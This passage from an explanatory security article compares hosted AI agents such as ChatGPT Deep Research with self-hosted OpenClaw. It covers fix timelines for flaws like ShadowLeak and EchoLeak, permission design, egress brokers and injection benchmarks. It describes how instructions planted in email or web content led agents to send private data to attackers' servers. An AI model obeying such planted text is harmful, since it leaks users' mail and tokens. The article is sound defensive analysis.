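| Scale of a breach | Possibly every customer | Usually one owner at a time | Usually one owner at a time |

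### How quickly fixes arrive

Advocates of hosted agents can point to the patching row. In early 2026, most exposed OpenClaw installations were still running old versions, whereas ChatGPT customers cannot stay on a version that OpenAI has replaced on its servers. But hosted providers have sometimes been slow to produce fixes.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
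| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| AgentForger (ChatGPT) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Four days |
| ClawJacked (OpenClaw) | February 2026 | February 2026 | Within 24 hours, then each owner had to update |

These cases don't show how long a typical fix takes, because researchers chose which ones to publish. The two quickest fixes were for ordinary software bugs, where the developers could remove a feature or correct a check. The slower fixes were for attacks in which text misled a model, and OpenAI's rule about web addresses shows that such a fix can leave another route open. A provider has no special advantage in stopping these attacks, but it can deliver any fix to all its customers in one day.

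Even if customers had known about ShadowLeak while they waited for a fix, they couldn't have stopped Deep Research from contacting unknown servers, though they could have disconnected Gmail. The owner of a self-hosted agent can block unknown addresses on the day she hears of an attack, without waiting for a vendor.

### What each side can fairly claim

For most people, the best argument for a hosted agent is that its protection doesn't depend on their skill. The user doesn't have to know what a loopback address is, keep a model server up to date or notice an exposed gateway. If malicious code runs, it usually runs on a temporary machine that the provider can delete. When thieves stole Drift's tokens, the companies involved could revoke them centrally. Nobody could centrally revoke tokens stolen from thousands of separate OpenClaw owners, many of whom might never learn of the theft.

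A provider can also compare activity across customers. A strange web request from one agent means little, but the same request from 500 agents within an hour is a clear warning. This is an advantage only if the provider looks for such patterns and tells customers what it finds. OpenAI's silence about the ShadowLeak fix shows that customers can't count on being told.

Self-hosting lets an owner check and limit what her agent does. She can read OpenClaw's code, keep complete logs, and put the agent behind a broker that rejects every unknown destination. Such a broker would have worked against ShadowLeak whatever the email said, because it doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack. She can also choose a model that resists injection well and replace it when a better one appears, instead of accepting the model a hosted product uses.

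A user who hosts her own agent must also hold her tokens herself to keep them out of a large collection that attracts thieves. If her agent reaches her mail through a company like Salesloft, a break-in there exposes her as it would any other customer. Large companies also hold her mailbox and chat account, whichever agent she uses.

These benefits require work that many owners won't do. 404 Media quotes O'Reilly, the penetration tester, advising owners to put agents behind a login, keep their control pages off the internet, run them in isolation and give them no more access than they need. An owner who follows this advice may be safer than a hosted customer. But an owner who installs OpenClaw with its default settings on an everyday laptop takes on the risks of self-hosting without using the control it offers.

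### Location and configuration

Many of the differences that people attribute to where an agent runs come from permissions that either kind of agent could have. Deep Research was vulnerable to ShadowLeak because it could read private mail and open any web address in the same session. An OpenClaw agent with those two permissions has the same weakness. A hosted agent that could read mail but could not send anything out would have been much safer than either.

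The same applies to approvals, memory and the range of connected accounts. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that what a workspace agent can reach depends on the permissions in each connected service, the actions an administrator has allowed and whose login the agent uses. In an ordinary ChatGPT session, the agent can often use the login of the person asking. In Slack, it generally uses a shared login or one set up by the agent's builder, because Slack can't pause the task to ask for another login.

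A colleague who can message the agent in Slack might therefore get information she couldn't open with her own login, unless the administrator has limited what the shared login can access. OpenClaw warns its owners about much the same problem when several people can message one agent.

Isolation also depends partly on configuration. Hosted agents are usually isolated by default, but Manus combined isolation with unrestricted network access. A self-hosted agent in a virtual machine with a strict broker can be more tightly confined. The choice of model doesn't depend on where the agent runs, unless the agent is fully local. In the DTap tests, the model affected resistance to planted instructions far more than the agent software did.

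None of this evidence gives a breach rate for hosted or self-hosted agents. Benchmarks such as *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which tests injections through email, files, web pages and group chats in a controlled but realistic setup, measure how agents respond to attacks, not how often real users suffer them. Counting published flaws won't work either, because researchers study popular products most, and anyone can examine OpenClaw's code but not ChatGPT's. A fair comparison would count incidents in the same way for two groups of similar users who had given their agents similar access. It would also need the providers' logs, because customers can't report leaks they never see, such as ShadowLeak.

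Some differences remain however carefully someone configures the agent. A hosted provider has to handle its customers' data, can change the product without asking them, and can lose many customers' tokens in one break-in. The owner of a self-hosted agent has to install fixes and detect intruders herself. If a serious flaw becomes public while she is away for two weeks, her agent will keep reading strangers' email with the old software until she returns, unless she set up automatic updates or switched the agent off before she left.
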